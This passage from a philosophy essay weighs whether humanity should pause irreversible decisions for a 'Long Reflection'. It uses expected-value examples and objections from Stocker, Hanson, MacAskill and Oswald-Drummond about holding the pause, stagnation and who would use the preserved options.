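She may be tempted to veto any verdict she dislikes, because the arguments against it will seem convincing to her. If she does that, she will always act on her present view and end up with 45, worse than if she had never waited. If she thinks the chance of her misusing the veto this way is more than 20%, she does better to promise to obey. She could reduce the temptation by deciding beforehand what would count as distortion, and by letting someone who doesn't know the verdict check for it.

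A promise can also persuade other people to wait. Supporters of replacement may agree to wait only if its opponents will accept the result, and the opponents may ask the same of them. But she can promise only on her own behalf. If everyone alive freely agreed to accept a verdict for replacement, they might count as having consented to be killed. After a few generations, however, everyone who made that promise would be dead, and their descendants would have as much reason to object as she does now. She could limit her promise to verdicts that forbid an irreversible act, and keep her veto over those that require one.

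The agent could also divide her resources between the two views in proportion to her credences. If the value of each share is proportional to its size, this is worse than devoting everything to her present view. Each unit devoted to her present view has an expected value of 55, and each unit devoted to the rival view has an expected value of −5, so a 70/30 split has an average expected value of 37 per unit.

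A split makes sense when the first resources a view receives matter much more than the last, and when spending on one view does no harm according to the other. For example, suppose that giving a view a share *s* of the resources is worth 100√*s* if the view is correct and nothing if it isn't. In expectation, giving everything to her present view is worth 70, a 70/30 split is worth 75, and the best split, about 84/16, is worth 76. So proportional division can be nearly as good as the best division, but only for projects like settling different planets, not for decisions like whether to kill someone, which she can't divide.

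### Could anyone hold the pause?

The calculations assume that the agent can wait by accepting a fixed loss. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity might have to make the decisions it wanted to postpone just to be able to wait. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for instance, might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People might also alter their minds to become better at moral inquiry, although whether they should is one of the questions for that inquiry.

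Hanson's related objection concerns small changes more than dramatic ones. People's choices about work, technology and family life influence each other, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that would be extremely hard to reverse. A government that tried to prevent every such change for centuries would have to interfere with ordinary life far more than one that only prevented nuclear war.

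This is a serious objection to postponing everything irreversible, but the agent can ask people to postpone only replacement and a permanent ban on it, while they go on changing in other ways. The EA Forum entry on the Long Reflection concludes from objections like these that it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as two separate stages, because people constantly have to trade one against the other. On that approach, she would compare what people would lose by preventing each irreversible change with what they could learn by waiting.

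Even a limited pause has to last, and Stocker points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, most of which would give up benefits for the sake of people they would never meet. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the agreement to pause would be selfishly rational. If people expect others to break it, they have less to gain by keeping it. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking it.

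The agent can add this risk to the example. Suppose that if the pause fails, people who care about neither view take over, and the outcome is worth −50 on both views, or −60 including the loss from waiting. If the verdict would otherwise be worth 75, waiting beats acting now only if the chance of failure is below about 15%. If the chance were 1% per century, the pause would have to end within about 1,600 years to stay below that limit, and it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

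A shorter reflection would therefore be safer. Stocker considers this the best reply to the worry about races. A planet-sized computer could perform far more operations in a second than all human brains have performed in history, so it might finish the reflection in days. But people would have to build it first and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so. Fast computation would also help little if moral progress depends on people living with the consequences of their ideas.

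### Would the pause make people wiser?

Stocker doubts that philosophy improves when philosophers have nothing to do but think. Thucydides wanted his history to be useful for all time, but he could not have written it without living through a particular war. Philosophers in a Long Reflection would also live in a particular society, and they might defend its practices as Aristotle defended slavery.

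A society that stopped growing might have further problems. In a growing economy, one person can become richer without making anyone else poorer. If the amount to share is fixed, people have more reason to compete for it through politics and to argue that their own group morally deserves more. Practical work also exposes some kinds of bad reasoning, since a badly designed bridge falls down. Without such checks, ideas could spread because they flatter people or because people are embarrassed to disagree.

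In the example, all this would make the verdict less reliable. If stagnation reduced its reliability from 90% to 75%, the agent would no longer gain by waiting, unless it could still compromise afterwards. Stagnation might also make the reflection less reliable the longer it lasted, in which case a verdict reached in the second century would deserve more trust than one reached in the hundredth.

Yet the pressures that people would lose are an unreliable guide to moral truth. A society can win wars and build good bridges while it keeps slaves. Commerce rewards firms for satisfying people who can pay, and the newcomers can neither pay nor protest. Competition might make people better at reasoning in general, but it is hard to see how it would help them judge whether replacement is wrong.

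The objection also depends on how much activity the pause would stop. Ord expects most kinds of progress to continue during a Long Reflection, and people could improve medicine or build cities without deciding the fate of other galaxies. Growth might eventually reach limits on Earth, but a reflection of a few centuries might end first.

Some safeguards could conflict, however. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that free migration would provide some evidence about which societies are better to live in, and that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous. A country that attracted enough people to reach the limit would have to turn newcomers away, and migration would then provide less evidence about how good it was to live there.

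### Who would use the options?

The value of waiting also depends on who decides afterwards. People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good sometimes argue that we should survive now and decide later, since our descendants could always choose to stop existing. Oswald-Drummond (2023) replies in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* that if the future is terrible, the people in charge will probably lack the power or the desire to make that choice. If they were wise and unselfish enough to make it, the future would be unlikely to have become so terrible.

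Oswald-Drummond quotes Gloor, who makes a similar point about views that prioritize preventing suffering. If people leave such views for a Long Reflection to assess, humanity will act on them only in a future run by careful altruists. These views are needed least in that future, because most of the worst outcomes will already have been avoided.

The same applies to replacing everyone with different people. If careful and unselfish people are in charge, the agent has reason to leave that question open for them, though they would be unlikely to do anything dreadful even without a Long Reflection. If the people in charge are selfish or cruel, they won't care what the reflection concluded. They might use the option the agent preserved for moral inquirers to replace everyone with people who are more obedient rather than happier.

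Oswald-Drummond concludes only that people should put some effort into improving the future humanity will have if it survives, not that they should make extinction more likely. Gloor also thinks part of the option value argument holds. Even good people can be wrong about which outcomes are terrible, and later generations may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. A Long Reflection could still prevent good people's mistakes, although it could do little about rulers who ignored it.

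So the agent has reason to work on who will hold power after the reflection as well as on the reflection itself. She could support independent courts, term limits, and rules that prevent any small group from ordering an irreversible act. If she can't make misuse unlikely enough, a permanent ban on replacement may be better than waiting, even though it would also bind wise people who had learned that she was wrong. But if selfish rulers could ignore the ban, acting now would also be worth less than the full 55, and a high chance of bad rulers would be a weaker reason to stop waiting.
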